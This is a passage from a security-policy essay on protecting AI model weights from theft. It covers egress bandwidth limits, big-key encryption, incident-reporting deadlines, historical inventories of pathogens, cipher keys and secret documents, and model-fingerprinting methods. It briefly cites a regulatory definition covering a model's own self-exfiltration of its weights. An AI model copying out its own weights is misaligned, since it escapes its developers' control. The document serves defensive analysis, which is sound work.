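This works as a balance for flows, and unlike the count of stored copies, it changes when a thief uploads a copy. If the developer can explain all but 5 gigabytes of traffic a day, a thief who uploads the file directly has to send less than 5 gigabytes a day to avoid detection. Data hidden inside real answers does not show up in this balance, so the developer has to check the answers too.

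False alarms also affect timely detection. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues give the false alarm rate for their check as 10⁻² in one place and 10⁻²% in another, which would mean 10,000 or 100 false alarms per million items checked. A security team could investigate 100 individually, but with 10,000 it would have to look for patterns, which would give a patient thief more opportunity to go undetected.

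A leak of model weights that takes 200 days is better for the developer than one that takes a day, even if nobody ever notices it, because the developer may have replaced the model with a better one before the thief has the last piece. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the stolen model may no longer be worth having by then. Plutonium, by contrast, is as useful to a thief after 200 days of theft as after one. This is a good argument about commercial espionage but a weaker one about safety, because a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon in January can still do so in August, even if better models have appeared since.

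### Limits on outgoing traffic in practice

In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had introduced such limits with the release of its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* calls them "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", where egress means data leaving a protected facility. They were among more than 100 security measures, which also included two-person approval for access to the weights and a list of programs allowed to run on staff computers.

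Anthropic's reasoning is the same as in the transfer-time formula. Because weights are large, limiting the outgoing rate makes them slow to remove, which helps the defender. If the system detects unusual bandwidth use, it can block the traffic. The company expects that its limits will eventually be low enough to make it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected, even for an attacker who has otherwise significantly compromised its systems. The announcement gives no figure for the limit, and its use of "over time" and "preliminary" suggests that the limits were not yet that low in 2025.

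Anthropic also reports a side benefit of limiting outgoing data. Its engineers first had to find out which systems were sending data and why, and this helped them detect and respond to other problems. Stocktaking has a similar benefit, since much of its value comes from what people have to tidy up beforehand.

These measures were mainly meant to counter sophisticated non-state attackers. The announcement is named after AI Safety Level 3, Anthropic's own standard, which differs from RAND's level 3. A state that can place an employee inside the company or tamper with the network equipment might be able to bypass the meter.

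In their April 2026 paper, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, still describe egress limits as a "promising defense". They also acknowledge the main drawback, that a strict limit can prevent legitimate users from receiving their answers.

Limiting traffic can greatly restrict a service. A terabyte a day is roughly 250 billion tokens of text, or 500 million answers of 500 tokens each. If the developer wanted 200 days of protection without checking any output, it would have to limit total traffic to 5 gigabytes a day, or 2.5 million such answers. That would be enough for a small government service but not for a popular commercial one. Images, video and the files that AI agents transfer take up far more space than text.

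Compression could make a lower limit more tolerable because text generally compresses much better than weights, but Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues warn that the same techniques could help a thief send out more information in each byte.

The developer can therefore either limit how much data leaves or check what leaves. A total limit is easier to defend because it requires no judgement about the content, and an inspector could verify it by reading a meter. Checking the content preserves the service but depends on more software, which more people have to trust. For the most dangerous models, a low total limit seems better, at least until somebody has tested the checks on models of that size.

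### Making a secret deliberately bulky

Egress limits work only if the thief has to move a lot of data, so they don't protect an ordinary encryption key. A thief who already has an encrypted backup of the weights needs only the 32-byte key, which could leave in under a millisecond even with a limit of 5 gigabytes a day.

Cryptographers have proposed making the key itself too large to steal quickly, an approach they call big-key cryptography. The developer fills a 1-terabyte store with random bits and uses it as follows:

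1. For each block of data it wants to encrypt, a computer chooses a random number and stores it with the block.
2. This number determines, say, 128 positions in the big key.
3. The computer reads the bits at those positions and combines them into an ordinary short key.
4. It encrypts the block with the short key and then erases the short key.

To decrypt the block, the computer reads the same positions again. A thief who has copied only part of the big key will usually lack some of the necessary bits. If the thief holds a fraction f of the key, the chance of having all 128 positions for a given block is

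f¹²⁸

The thief's chance is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ with half the key and about one in 700,000 with 90% of it. This formula applies to a thief who copies parts of the key unchanged. A thief who stores some other summary of the key could do a little better, so a careful designer would read more positions.

A serious limitation of the approach is that its protection depends on what the thief gets first. If the thief copies part of the big key and the developer encrypts a backup afterwards, the new random numbers determine positions that the thief couldn't have predicted. But if the thief has the encrypted backup first and then breaks into the machine with the big key, the thief can calculate the short keys there and send out only those. A 1-terabyte backup divided into 1-megabyte blocks has a million short keys, which total 32 megabytes. At 5 gigabytes a day, the thief could send them out in about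 nine minutes.

A long encryption key also gives no protection once the computer has decrypted the weights to run the model, because a thief can then copy them without the key.

If the developer padded the weights to slow their transfer, by storing each parameter with unnecessary precision or adding parameters that do nothing, an insider stealing them could remove the padding before sending the file. Only information the model needs therefore counts towards the transfer time. Useful parameters are harder to remove, but they make the model slower and more expensive to run.

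Making a secret large does not remove the need to limit the connection. Over an unrestricted link of 10 gigabits a second, a 10-terabyte secret could be copied out in a little over two hours. Big keys are probably most useful for backups that the developer stores separately from the key machine, because a thief would have to break into two places in an inconvenient order.

### Reporting deadlines

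If the theft succeeds, the developer may have to tell the authorities. Three sets of rules in Europe and the United States impose deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents, but they differ on whether the theft of weights counts as one.

Companies that sign the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (July 2025) agree to send an initial report within five days of learning, or having a well-founded suspicion, that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, except in exceptional circumstances. Such breaches include "(self-)exfiltration of model weights", which the code defines as when an unauthorised actor or the model itself accesses weights or transfers them from secure storage, and they must be reported even if nobody is hurt. The company must update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and send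 a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But according to the copy of the law in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), unauthorised access to weights or their exfiltration counts as an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A developer whose best model has just been stolen may therefore not have to report the theft under this provision.

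New York's RAISE Act was broader at first. An earlier text, published by the New York State Senate, covered the theft, accidental release or escape of weights if the incident was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties without enough detail, and signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and that they bring the act closer to the Californian law. The replacement text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same condition of death or bodily injury.

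New York kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours, which starts when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) contrasts this with California's 15 days and notes that separate state rules are in tension with the Trump administration's wish for a single federal law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

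| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Normal deadline | Does a theft count if nobody is hurt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, for signatories | 5 days | Yes |
| California SB 53 | In force | 15 days | No, under the provision on weights |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | No, under the provision on weights |

At 1 terabyte a day, a 1-terabyte model takes a day to send out, less time than any of the three deadlines allows. Even a 24-hour report would usually arrive after the thief had started to use the model.

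The deadlines also cover a different interval from the IAEA's goals. The agency's month starts when the state takes the material, so inspectors have to visit often enough to discover the loss within that month. The AI deadlines start when the company discovers the incident, suspects it or learns certain facts. A company that takes a year to notice a theft and reports it the next day meets the deadline in all three cases. A rule closer to the nuclear one would set a maximum time for detecting a transfer of a given size, and would let somebody test the company's alarms by sending out harmless data at various speeds.

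A late report can still be useful. The European report has to describe the chain of events and the company's recommendations to the authorities. If the thief entered through a flaw in widely used software, officials can warn other developers who use it. If the stolen model is good at finding weaknesses in computer systems, operators of hospitals and power grids can fix their own systems sooner. Police and intelligence services can start looking for the people and hardware involved while the evidence is fresh.

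Whether an incident report helps warn other developers depends on whom the authorities tell. California and New York exempt these reports from public records laws, which protects the victim's security and trade secrets. New York's office can choose to share a report with other government bodies. The public will get only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York, and these will come too late to warn another developer about an attack in progress.

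The most useful reports would be about thefts that failed. If a developer stops a leak after the thief has taken 10% of a model, the thief probably has nothing that works, and other companies may still have time to close the same route. The European definition seems to cover this case, because it requires only unauthorised access, not a complete transfer. Under the Californian and New York provisions on weights, the developer would not have to report the attempt.

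## Pathogens, cipher keys and secret documents: accounting for other things that can be copied

Governments have kept inventories of pathogens, cipher keys and secret documents for decades, even though all three can be copied. A laboratory can grow a large batch of anthrax bacteria from a tiny sample, a clerk can photograph a page of cipher settings, and anyone with a photocopier can duplicate a secret report. The results of these inventories are probably the best available evidence of how well a register of model weights would work.

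### Dangerous pathogens

The United States regulates laboratories that hold "select agents", microbes and toxins that could serve as weapons, such as anthrax, plague and ricin. After someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, Congress required every laboratory with such material to register it. Each laboratory must have a security plan and an inventory, and the government checks everyone who will have access against criminal, immigration and terrorism records.

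The inventory rules distinguish living microbes, which can grow, from toxins, which can't. The US National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) reprints them. For a toxin, a laboratory has to record how much it started with, how much it has now, and how much it used or destroyed. For a microbe in long-term storage, it records the quantity only when it acquires or transfers the sample, but it also has to record who took the sample out of the freezer and when they put it back. The exemptions differ too. A 2017 revision let a researcher hold up to 1 gram of ricin without registering, a threshold that is in effect a "significant quantity" for ricin, but no amount of live plague bacteria is exempt.

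The committee wanted to stop counting vials of microbes altogether. A thief needs only a trace from one vial, too little for anyone to notice, and can grow the rest elsewhere. A bacterium that divides every 30 minutes has about a billion descendants after 15 hours:

2³⁰ ≈ 1.07 billion

An unchanged vial count therefore doesn't show that nobody has taken anything. The committee concluded that such counts are unreliable and give "a false sense of security". It recommended counting vials only when they travel between laboratories. Otherwise a laboratory should record which agents it has, where they are, who has access to them and when, and what they are for. The records should cover working cultures as well as frozen stocks, since a thief can use either.

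Controlling access to pathogens is difficult. One proposal was a two-person rule, like the one for nuclear weapons, in which one person works while another watches. The directors of the major American maximum-containment laboratories objected that an observer would add stress and distraction to dangerous work, and asked for video monitoring instead. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, found that neither method was effective as laboratories then practised it. Even a careful observer might miss the theft of a minute amount. The board settled on electronic identity cards and logs of everyone entering and leaving. It also recommended, mainly for safety reasons, that nobody work alone.

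The committee had no data showing that access logs catch thieves better than vial counts do. It admitted that success is hard to measure, because there would be no attacks whether a policy worked or was never needed. Its case against counting follows from biology and is hard to dispute, but its case for access control is closer to a judgement that nothing better exists.

Regulators took its advice about people more readily than its advice about vials. Since 2012 they have put the most dangerous agents in a separate tier, and laboratories must assess whether staff are suitable before giving them access to these agents, then keep watching for warning signs. But under the Federal Select Agent Program's *Responsible Official Resource Manual*, a laboratory is still "accountable for each vial" in its inventory. In September 2022 the programme revised its *Guidance on the Inventory of Select Agents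 and Toxins* to "enhance material accountability", according to the document's revision history. The US health department's preparedness office (ASPR) followed with its *Guidance on the Inventory of Biological Material* (2024), which recommends similar practice for biological material outside the select-agent rules.

The regulators have a point, because counting reveals mistakes. In 2009 the US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick suspended most of its research to search its freezers and found more than 9,000 vials that were missing from its database. Some had belonged to scientists who had left long before. No one had stolen the vials, but the institute had not been guarding them as select agents.

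Fort Detrick also shows the limits of vetting. The Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist there who was in charge of a flask of anthrax spores, sent the 2001 anthrax letters. Ivins died before any trial, and a later scientific review found that the genetic evidence alone did not prove where the spores came from. If the department was right, the thief was the person the institute trusted to look after the material.

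### The two smallpox collections

Anthrax bacteria live in soil in many countries, so a group can find a supply that was never in any inventory. Smallpox is a closer match for a secret model, because the virus has no natural source left. After the last natural case in 1977, the World Health Organization (WHO) persuaded the dozens of laboratories that still had the virus to destroy their stocks or hand them over, and by 1984 only two authorised collections remained. One, with about 450 samples, is at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta. The other, with about 120, moved from Moscow to Vector, a research centre in Siberia, in 1994. WHO inspectors visit both every two years.

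Smallpox virus is about as easy to inventory as anything that multiplies can be, because it is officially held at only two sites, the list of samples is short and almost everyone agrees that it is dangerous. The inventory was still incomplete. On 1 July 2014 a scientist clearing out a storage room on the campus of the US National Institutes of Health found six sealed vials of the virus from the 1950s in a cardboard box. The room belonged to a laboratory that had passed from one agency to another in 1972, and the vials seem to have passed with it unnoticed. The CDC grew live virus from two of the six, some sixty years after they were freeze-dried. A search of the campus that summer found other forgotten select agents, including ricin and plague.

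No inspection at Atlanta or in Siberia could have revealed these vials, since neither collection was missing anything. After defecting, Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, described a more serious omission, saying the programme had produced smallpox virus by the ton elsewhere while the official Soviet collection sat in Moscow. Someone who could build the virus from DNA fragments wouldn't need a vial. In 2017 Canadian researchers announced that they had built horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from fragments they had ordered by mail for about $100,000.

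Consolidating the stocks was still worthwhile because it left two freezers, instead of dozens, that a thief could rob or a careless technician could contaminate. A forgotten sample from 1954 is less dangerous than stocks in seventy working laboratories. But the two lists covered only the authorised collections, and more stock was found in an American government building only by accident.

### Cipher keys

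A cipher machine scrambles a message according to settings called a key, and the receiver needs the same kind of machine and the same key to unscramble it. Designers assume that an enemy will eventually capture a machine, so secrecy has to depend on the key. In January 1968 North Korea seized the American spy ship *Pueblo*, which carried a KW-7, then the most widely used American cipher machine. By then John Walker was selling the Soviets the key lists, without which they could not read American traffic. The U.S. Naval Institute recounts that the services, relying on the secrecy of those lists, thought they could live with the loss of the machine.

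The U.S. Navy accounts for cipher keys in roughly the same way a nuclear power plant accounts for fuel assemblies. Each list, card or tape is an item with a serial number. *Operations Billet Specialty*, a Navy document, describes a central office that keeps the official record for every Navy account. When the watch changes, the new supervisor and a witness inventory everything at the station and check the key lists for missing pages. No single person should be able to open the safe that holds the most sensitive keys. When a key expires, two people destroy it and sign a record of its destruction.

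Custodians in Walker's day already kept serial-numbered inventories and destruction records, but these could not show that a key list had been photographed. Walker, a Navy communications specialist, went to the Soviet embassy in Washington in late 1967 and offered to spy. According to USNI News (2014), the papers he brought included the following month's settings for the KL-47 cipher machine. KGB officers recognised the markings from documents they had bought from another spy, and accepted the list as genuine. Over the next years Walker photographed key lists and put them back. On the supply ship *Niagara Falls* he was the custodian responsible for the inventory of keys he was copying.

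Walker retired in 1976, but his friend Jerry Whitworth kept copying keys until 1984. In those seventeen years, the copying never caused an inventory to come up short. The ring ended because Walker's former wife, Barbara, told the FBI about it in November 1984. The bureau did nothing at first, partly because she was an alcoholic. Agents in another office took her more seriously and tapped Walker's phone. They followed him to a roadside in Maryland, where he left a package for the Soviets, and arrested him in May 1985.

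Laura Heath, a US Army major, analysed one of the systems Walker compromised, the broadcast that carried orders to all Navy ships at sea. Her analysis was a master's thesis, described in the blog post *Masters thesis analysis of spy case* (2005). The security expert Bruce Schneier reprints the abstract in Schneier (2009), *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System*. It concludes that far too many people had access to the keys, and that the auditing methods were "incapable, even in theory, of detecting illicit copying". A reader's comment on an earlier post, Schneier (2005), quotes a critic who found the thesis technically inaccurate but allowed that some of its conclusions about key distribution might be valid. The point about auditing doesn't depend on the technical details of cipher machines, because copying a key leaves the original in place, which is also why a material balance misses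 a copied weight file.

Captain Esmond Smith of the US Navy was less pessimistic about the rules, arguing in *Ultra and the Walker Case* (Smith, 1997) that the procedures for handling keys would have given adequate protection if everyone had followed them. This could be true of the procedures that keep one person from being alone with a key, since Walker would then have needed an accomplice or an inattentive colleague. It can't be true of the inventories, because even a perfectly kept inventory would have balanced after Walker copied the keys.

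### Why nobody suspected the keys

Soviet intelligence ships also kept appearing where and when they could watch American exercises, and Soviet ships and submarines improved faster than analysts expected. Rich Haver, a senior analyst in naval intelligence, began to suspect in the early 1970s that something was wrong, but had no proof. Investigators usually blamed careless talk or predictable routines.

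Smith compares this with the German navy in the Second World War, which never discovered that the British were reading its messages. Its commanders became suspicious several times, but the service that investigated was also responsible for the ciphers, and it kept finding other explanations. Smith suspects that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which set the rules for American keys, had a similar bias. The British, by contrast, noticed that the Germans were reading British naval traffic and changed the cipher. An AI developer that finds a rival's model oddly similar to its own would face the same temptation to look for explanations other than a failure of its own security, so someone else should probably investigate.

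Another reason to believe the keys were safe was that replacing cipher systems across the whole fleet would have been enormously expensive, and nobody wanted to order it without hard evidence. Smith adds that replacing them might not have helped, because Walker and Whitworth would have passed on the new material too.

### What changed after Walker

The Navy and NSA afterwards relied more heavily on measures that limit what one person can copy, such as tamper-evident packaging. A sealed plastic canister holds a roll of key tape, and the operator pulls out one segment at a time. Anyone who wants to photograph next week's settings has to pull out the tape or break the canister, leaving a physical trace that the next inspection should reveal. The operator can still copy today's segment, but the packaging may limit a spy to copying one day's keys unnoticed instead of a month's.

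Electronic distribution goes further:

1. A central site generates the new key and encrypts it with another key that the ship's equipment already holds.
2. It sends the encrypted version, which clerks and radio operators can handle without learning anything useful.
3. The equipment on the ship decrypts the key internally and loads it into the cipher machine, and nobody has to see it.

This is the same idea as keeping the key to a weight file inside approved hardware. Keys still have to be accounted for, though. The U.S. Marine Corps' *EKMS-1E* (2017), the manual for the electronic system, has rules for issuing, accounting for and disposing of them, though computers now do much of this work. Security still depends on trusting the people who maintain the equipment, but there are far fewer of them than there were radio operators who held key lists.

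### Keys expire

The protection that did most to limit Walker's damage was older than any of this. Keys have a short life. The U.S. Navy's *Radioman 3 & 2* (1978), a training manual, tells operators to insert a new key card in the broadcast receiver for each radio day, about 45 minutes before the daily restart. Yesterday's card doesn't open today's messages. Roughly,

messages exposed = days of keys copied × messages per day

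A Soviet defector told the FBI that Walker's material had let the KGB decipher over a million messages. That averages about 160 a day over seventeen years. A single day's stolen keys would have done little harm, but deciphering a million messages took years of steady copying. Each delivery also risked exposure, and the FBI eventually caught Walker making one.

Expiry also works even if nobody notices a theft. The Navy's schedule required new settings every day, and each change made any stolen copy of the old ones useless for new traffic. Expiry doesn't protect messages the enemy has already recorded. Smith thinks that many of the deciphered messages were months old and of doubtful tactical use by the time the Soviets read them. He thinks the worst damage was probably what the messages taught the Soviet navy about its own weaknesses and about future American weapons. That information stayed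 valuable long after the keys had expired.

Model weights can't expire in this way. A key is a random number that is useful only because the Navy's equipment accepts it, so the Navy can make every copy worthless by changing which key the equipment accepts. A developer that suspects a theft can immediately retire the model from its own servers, but the thief can still run the stolen copy. Replacing a key also costs almost nothing, whereas replacing a model requires another training run and leaves the stolen one as capable as before.

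Walker had to keep stealing cipher keys because each batch expired. Someone who steals a model has to succeed only once, so investigators don't get the time that repeated deliveries would give them. A developer can change passwords, access permissions and the keys to its encrypted backups, which may block a way in that a thief has found, but this has no effect on weights that have already been stolen.

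### Numbered copies of secret documents

Governments have long numbered the copies of their most secret documents, as in "copy 7 of 15". According to the U.S. Navy's *Electronics Material Officer*, a Top Secret control officer records where each one came from, every move between offices, who holds it now and what finally happened to it. The officer must circulate as little Top Secret information as possible, and each document must go directly to its recipient, with no standard routing list. In communications centres, where Walker worked, messages that are only being relayed may come under the communications supervisor's control instead of the officer's.

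The best-known failure of such a system happened at RAND, which now publishes security levels for AI weights. In the late 1960s, the Pentagon compiled a secret history of the Vietnam War in 47 volumes and produced only 15 sets. In 1969, Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst with authorised access, began taking volumes home, photocopying them at a friend's office and returning them, so every volume was still in its recorded place. His children helped cut the "Top Secret" markings off the photocopies. The New York Times began publishing the history in June 1971.

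The register did help afterwards. So few people had handled the study that Ellsberg was a suspect within days. But he had expected to go to prison, and copied the papers anyway. The threat of identification deters people who want to keep their jobs and their freedom, and perhaps it deterred others at RAND. It does little to deter someone acting from conviction, or a foreign agent who plans to be abroad before being identified. The charges against Ellsberg were dismissed in 1973 because of government misconduct, so tracing the leak to him did not lead to punishment.

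Logging each act of copying is more useful for tracing a leak than keeping an inventory of copies. In 2017 the news site The Intercept asked the US government about a secret NSA report it had received. NSA's logs showed that six people had printed the report, and that one of them, a contractor named Reality Winner, had emailed the site from a work computer. The FBI arrested Winner two days before the article appeared, and a court later sentenced her to more than five years in prison. The logs did not prevent the leak, but they narrowed the suspects from a very large workforce to six people almost immediately.

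Access records become more powerful when someone leaks repeatedly. Suppose 1,000 people work in an agency and 40 of them have seen the first leaked document, which leaves 40 suspects. Then a second document leaks, which 35 people have seen. If access to the two was otherwise unrelated, the expected number of people who saw both is

1 + 39 × 34 ÷ 999 ≈ 2.3

The 1 is the leaker, who must be on both lists. A third leak would usually leave only that person. A spy like Walker, who sold documents and keys for years, gives investigators many lists to compare, provided somebody knows what leaked. The theft of a model's weights gives them one list. If 40 engineers could read the file, there are 40 suspects, and the thief has no reason to come back and shorten the list. Developers therefore have more to gain from keeping that first list short than an intelligence agency does. (Marking each copy of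 a model so that it betrays its origin is a separate possibility, like changing a few words in each copy of a memo.)

Logs are only as trustworthy as the people who can alter or avoid them. Edward Snowden, who copied a huge collection of NSA documents in 2013, was a systems administrator. Six months later, officials said they might never know everything he had taken, because the Hawaii facility where he worked lacked up-to-date monitoring software. The NSA still had all the documents he copied, but it could not list what had leaked.

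An inventory of carriers showed no loss when Ellsberg had copied thousands of pages, but it can also show a loss when nothing is missing. In July 2004 the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory halted nearly all its work after an inventory showed that two disks of classified data were missing. After months of searching, investigators concluded that the disks had never existed. Staff had entered bar codes for them in the register in advance but never made the disks.

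In all three fields, officials control people, carriers and places. They decide who may open the freezer, they seal the canister of key tape, and they record whose safe holds copy 7. They can't measure how much of the pathogen, the key or the text exists. The forgotten smallpox vials were found only when someone cleaned out a room, and Walker's photographs only after his marriage had failed. Where accounting for copyable things has limited the harm, it has done so by reducing the number of places and people to watch, or by making stolen copies worthless after a set time. A developer can apply the first method to model weights.

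## Finding copies that nobody has declared

Keeping a model in fewer places protects only the copies that somebody knows about. The IAEA had a similar blind spot until 1991, when it discovered that much of Iraq's nuclear programme had never been declared. It has since developed ways to look for undeclared material by the traces that a nuclear programme can hardly avoid leaving.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

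Before the Gulf War, inspectors regularly checked the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad. After the war, the UN Security Council gave them much wider powers, and they found that Iraq had also been enriching uranium, partly in other buildings on the same site. It was using calutrons, which separate isotopes with large magnets. In June 1991, inspectors photographed trucks taking calutrons away from a site near Fallujah while Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads.

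The inspectors could still account for the highly enriched fuel that Iraq had declared, because the hidden programme used other uranium. According to Bytchkov and Carlson, in *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture*, inspectors before 1991 worked facility by facility. For each type of plant, the agency considered every plausible way of removing a significant quantity of declared material. This approach would not have led an inspector to an undeclared building.

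The agency's reform plan, Programme 93+2, led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, which a state accepts on top of its ordinary safeguards agreement. More than 140 states have brought it into force. These states must declare uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, enrichment research even if it involves no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can usually visit these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site. Analysts in Vienna compare the declarations with satellite images, trade records and scientific papers.

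Analysts decide where to look using acquisition path analysis. They list the plausible routes by which a particular state could obtain weapon material, such as diverting declared fuel, misusing a declared reactor or building a secret enrichment plant. They then estimate how long each step would take that state and prioritize the routes that look most feasible. A secret centrifuge plant, for example, needs uranium, a factory to turn the uranium into gas, special materials and trained staff, and analysts can look for each of these.

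According to Bytchkov and Carlson, the whole safeguards system is based on the assumption that a state breaking its agreement will generate "indications (anomalies)" that inspectors should be able to detect. That is reasonable for an enrichment plant, which leaves traces even after its owner has removed it.

### What a cotton cloth can reveal

Enrichment plants generally handle uranium as a gas, and small amounts escape when workers connect and disconnect equipment. The gas reacts with moisture in the air to form particles about a micrometre across, which settle on floors, ledges and ventilation ducts. An inspector wipes these surfaces with a clean cotton cloth about 10 cm square, seals the cloth in a bag and sends it to a laboratory.

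A uranium oxide particle one micrometre across weighs about 6 trillionths of a gram but contains about 13 billion uranium atoms. A laboratory can measure what share of those atoms is uranium-235 with a mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by mass. Natural uranium is 0.7% uranium-235, so a single particle at 20% is evidence that enriched uranium has been in the building, even if thousands of ordinary particles surround it. The evidence lasts because uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years.

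Iran renovated the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran before it let inspectors take swipe samples there in August 2003. The samples still contained enriched uranium, and that October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges at the workshop with uranium gas. Some particles were highly enriched, which Iran blamed on contaminated imported parts. Later samples of Pakistani centrifuge parts largely supported this explanation. The particles were therefore good evidence that enriched uranium had been in the workshop, but they could not by themselves show who had enriched it.

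A weight file on a disk gives off nothing like this. The nearest equivalent is the data that remains when someone deletes an unencrypted copy without overwriting it. A forensic examiner may recover fragments, and a few kilobytes of unaltered weights should be enough to identify the model. But the examiner needs the disk, and a file encrypted before it was stored leaves no readable fragments.

The acquisition paths are also short. A state can train, distil, download or steal a model, and only training requires an industrial plant. Running a stolen copy requires chips and power, which are conspicuous only at large scale. The running copy also produces answers, so inspectors who suspect a particular model can examine either its weights or its answers. A developer can also mark each copy before handing it over.

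The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) groups model identification methods by the access they require. Comparing weights requires the weight file, but anyone who can query a model can compare its behaviour with another model's.

| Method | Access to the suspect model | What the developer needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing weights | The weight file | The original weights, or a sample of them | Cannot link a distilled model to its teacher |
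| Comparing answers | The ability to ask questions | The original model, or a record of its training | The operator can change or refuse answers |
| Marks in each copy | The file or its answers | A secret list of marks, added in advance | Holders can blend their copies |

### Do two weight files share an origin?

Investigators need more than a matching hash to recognise an altered copy. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that the units inside a neural network have no natural order. An engineer can shuffle the thousands of units in each layer and reconnect them without changing any of the model's answers. Two models that started from different random numbers are therefore unlikely to have similar units in the same positions. Fine-tuning, however, alters each unit slightly but leaves it where it was.

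The basic test has four steps:

1. Take the same layer from both models and measure how similar each unit in one is to each unit in the other.
2. Pair up the units so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Check how closely the pairing follows the original order, with unit 1 matched to unit 1, unit 2 to unit 2 and so on.
4. Calculate how likely such a result would be for independent models, and combine the results from all layers.

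Ten units can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, and a real layer has thousands of units, so a close match by chance is practically impossible. Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 public models with the same architecture, which make 210 pairs. It identified all 69 related pairs. For Llama 2 and its fine-tuned versions, the probability of a chance match was below 10⁻³⁰⁷, about the smallest number the software could represent. One of these versions had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 was originally trained on.

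A thief can defeat this version by shuffling the units, so the researchers built a second test. It pairs the units twice, using a different set of signals from each unit each time, and checks whether the pairings agree. Shuffling moves both sets of signals together, so the pairings still agree. The test still recognised a model after the researchers retrained any one of its 32 blocks of this kind from scratch. It also identified the layers of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta used to make the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. The test has no mathematically guaranteed false alarm rate, but its results on 141 pairs of unrelated models looked much as they would with such a guarantee.

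Other researchers have since reduced the data and time such tests need. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, July 2026) describes a tool that reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model and produces a result in about two minutes. When tested on 13 models with well-documented parents, it found the right parent every time, and it made no false match in 107 comparisons with unrelated models. A version of Mistral-7B compressed to about a quarter of its size scored 0.998 for similarity with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape.

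The tool can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model. Merging roughly means averaging the parents' weights, so each sampled number in the merged model is close to an average of the parents' corresponding numbers, weighted in the same proportions throughout. With enough samples, ordinary regression can recover those proportions. For one model whose maker had published them as 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, Bin Adil and Aamir recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. However, the user has to name the possible parents first, and the tool reported this case as ambiguous because two of the parents were so similar.

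It failed to link SOLAR-10.7B to its parent, because SOLAR's makers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers. Bin Adil and Aamir also acknowledge that published attacks have beaten fingerprints (identifying features of a model) that researchers once thought robust. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) instead compares how test inputs move through the layers of each model. It reports 100% correct results for both related and unrelated models in its main setting, and the combination of three measures held up best under fine-tuning, pruning, compression and merging.

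These results are impressive, but the people who altered most of the test models weren't trying to hide anything. A dispute can also remain open when the evidence is public. In July 2025 an anonymous group published *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, which argued that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. The group measured how widely the attention weights vary in each layer and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models. Unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied the charge, the analysis disappeared from the public site that hosted it, and no neutral party could rerun it.

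An inspectorate could do that job. It might not need a full copy of the developer's model, because a modelDNA fingerprint takes up only about 1.5 megabytes. But it would need the suspect's weights, and a company or government that had stolen a model would be unlikely to hand them over.

### Recognising a model from its answers

If the suspect model is available only as an online service, investigators can examine only its output. Similar wording is weak evidence of copying, since many models learned from similar text. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) instead look for unusual mistakes that the suspect model shares with the original.

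The original model answered 3,000 multiple-choice questions, of which 40 were kept for the test. It had answered these 40 wrongly, consistently and with confidence, and an unrelated model seldom gave the same answers. In one example, a related fine-tuned model matched the original's answers on 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated model matched 10.

The full test covered 770 pairs of models, of which 98 were related through fine-tuning, merging, compression or distillation. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the method detected 87.8% of the related pairs, compared with 19.4% for the best of four earlier methods. Changing the system prompt or the settings for generating text reduced detection only slightly, and checking a model took 38 seconds. Zhang and colleagues did not test an operator who tries to evade detection. The questions come mainly from one public collection, so an operator could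 train the model to answer questions from that collection differently.

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use the order in which a model saw its training data, which is harder to imitate. Models memorize recent examples slightly better than early ones, so a developer can check whether a suspect model assigns higher probability to later examples in the developer's training data than to earlier ones. If the developer shuffled the data at random, an independent model would show this pattern only by chance, and the false alarm rate is known exactly.

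For all but six of the more than 40 fine-tuned models tested, the probability of a coincidence was at most about one in 100 million. In the three cases with the weakest evidence, fine-tuning had also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test usually needs many queries, and the developer must have kept a record of the training order.

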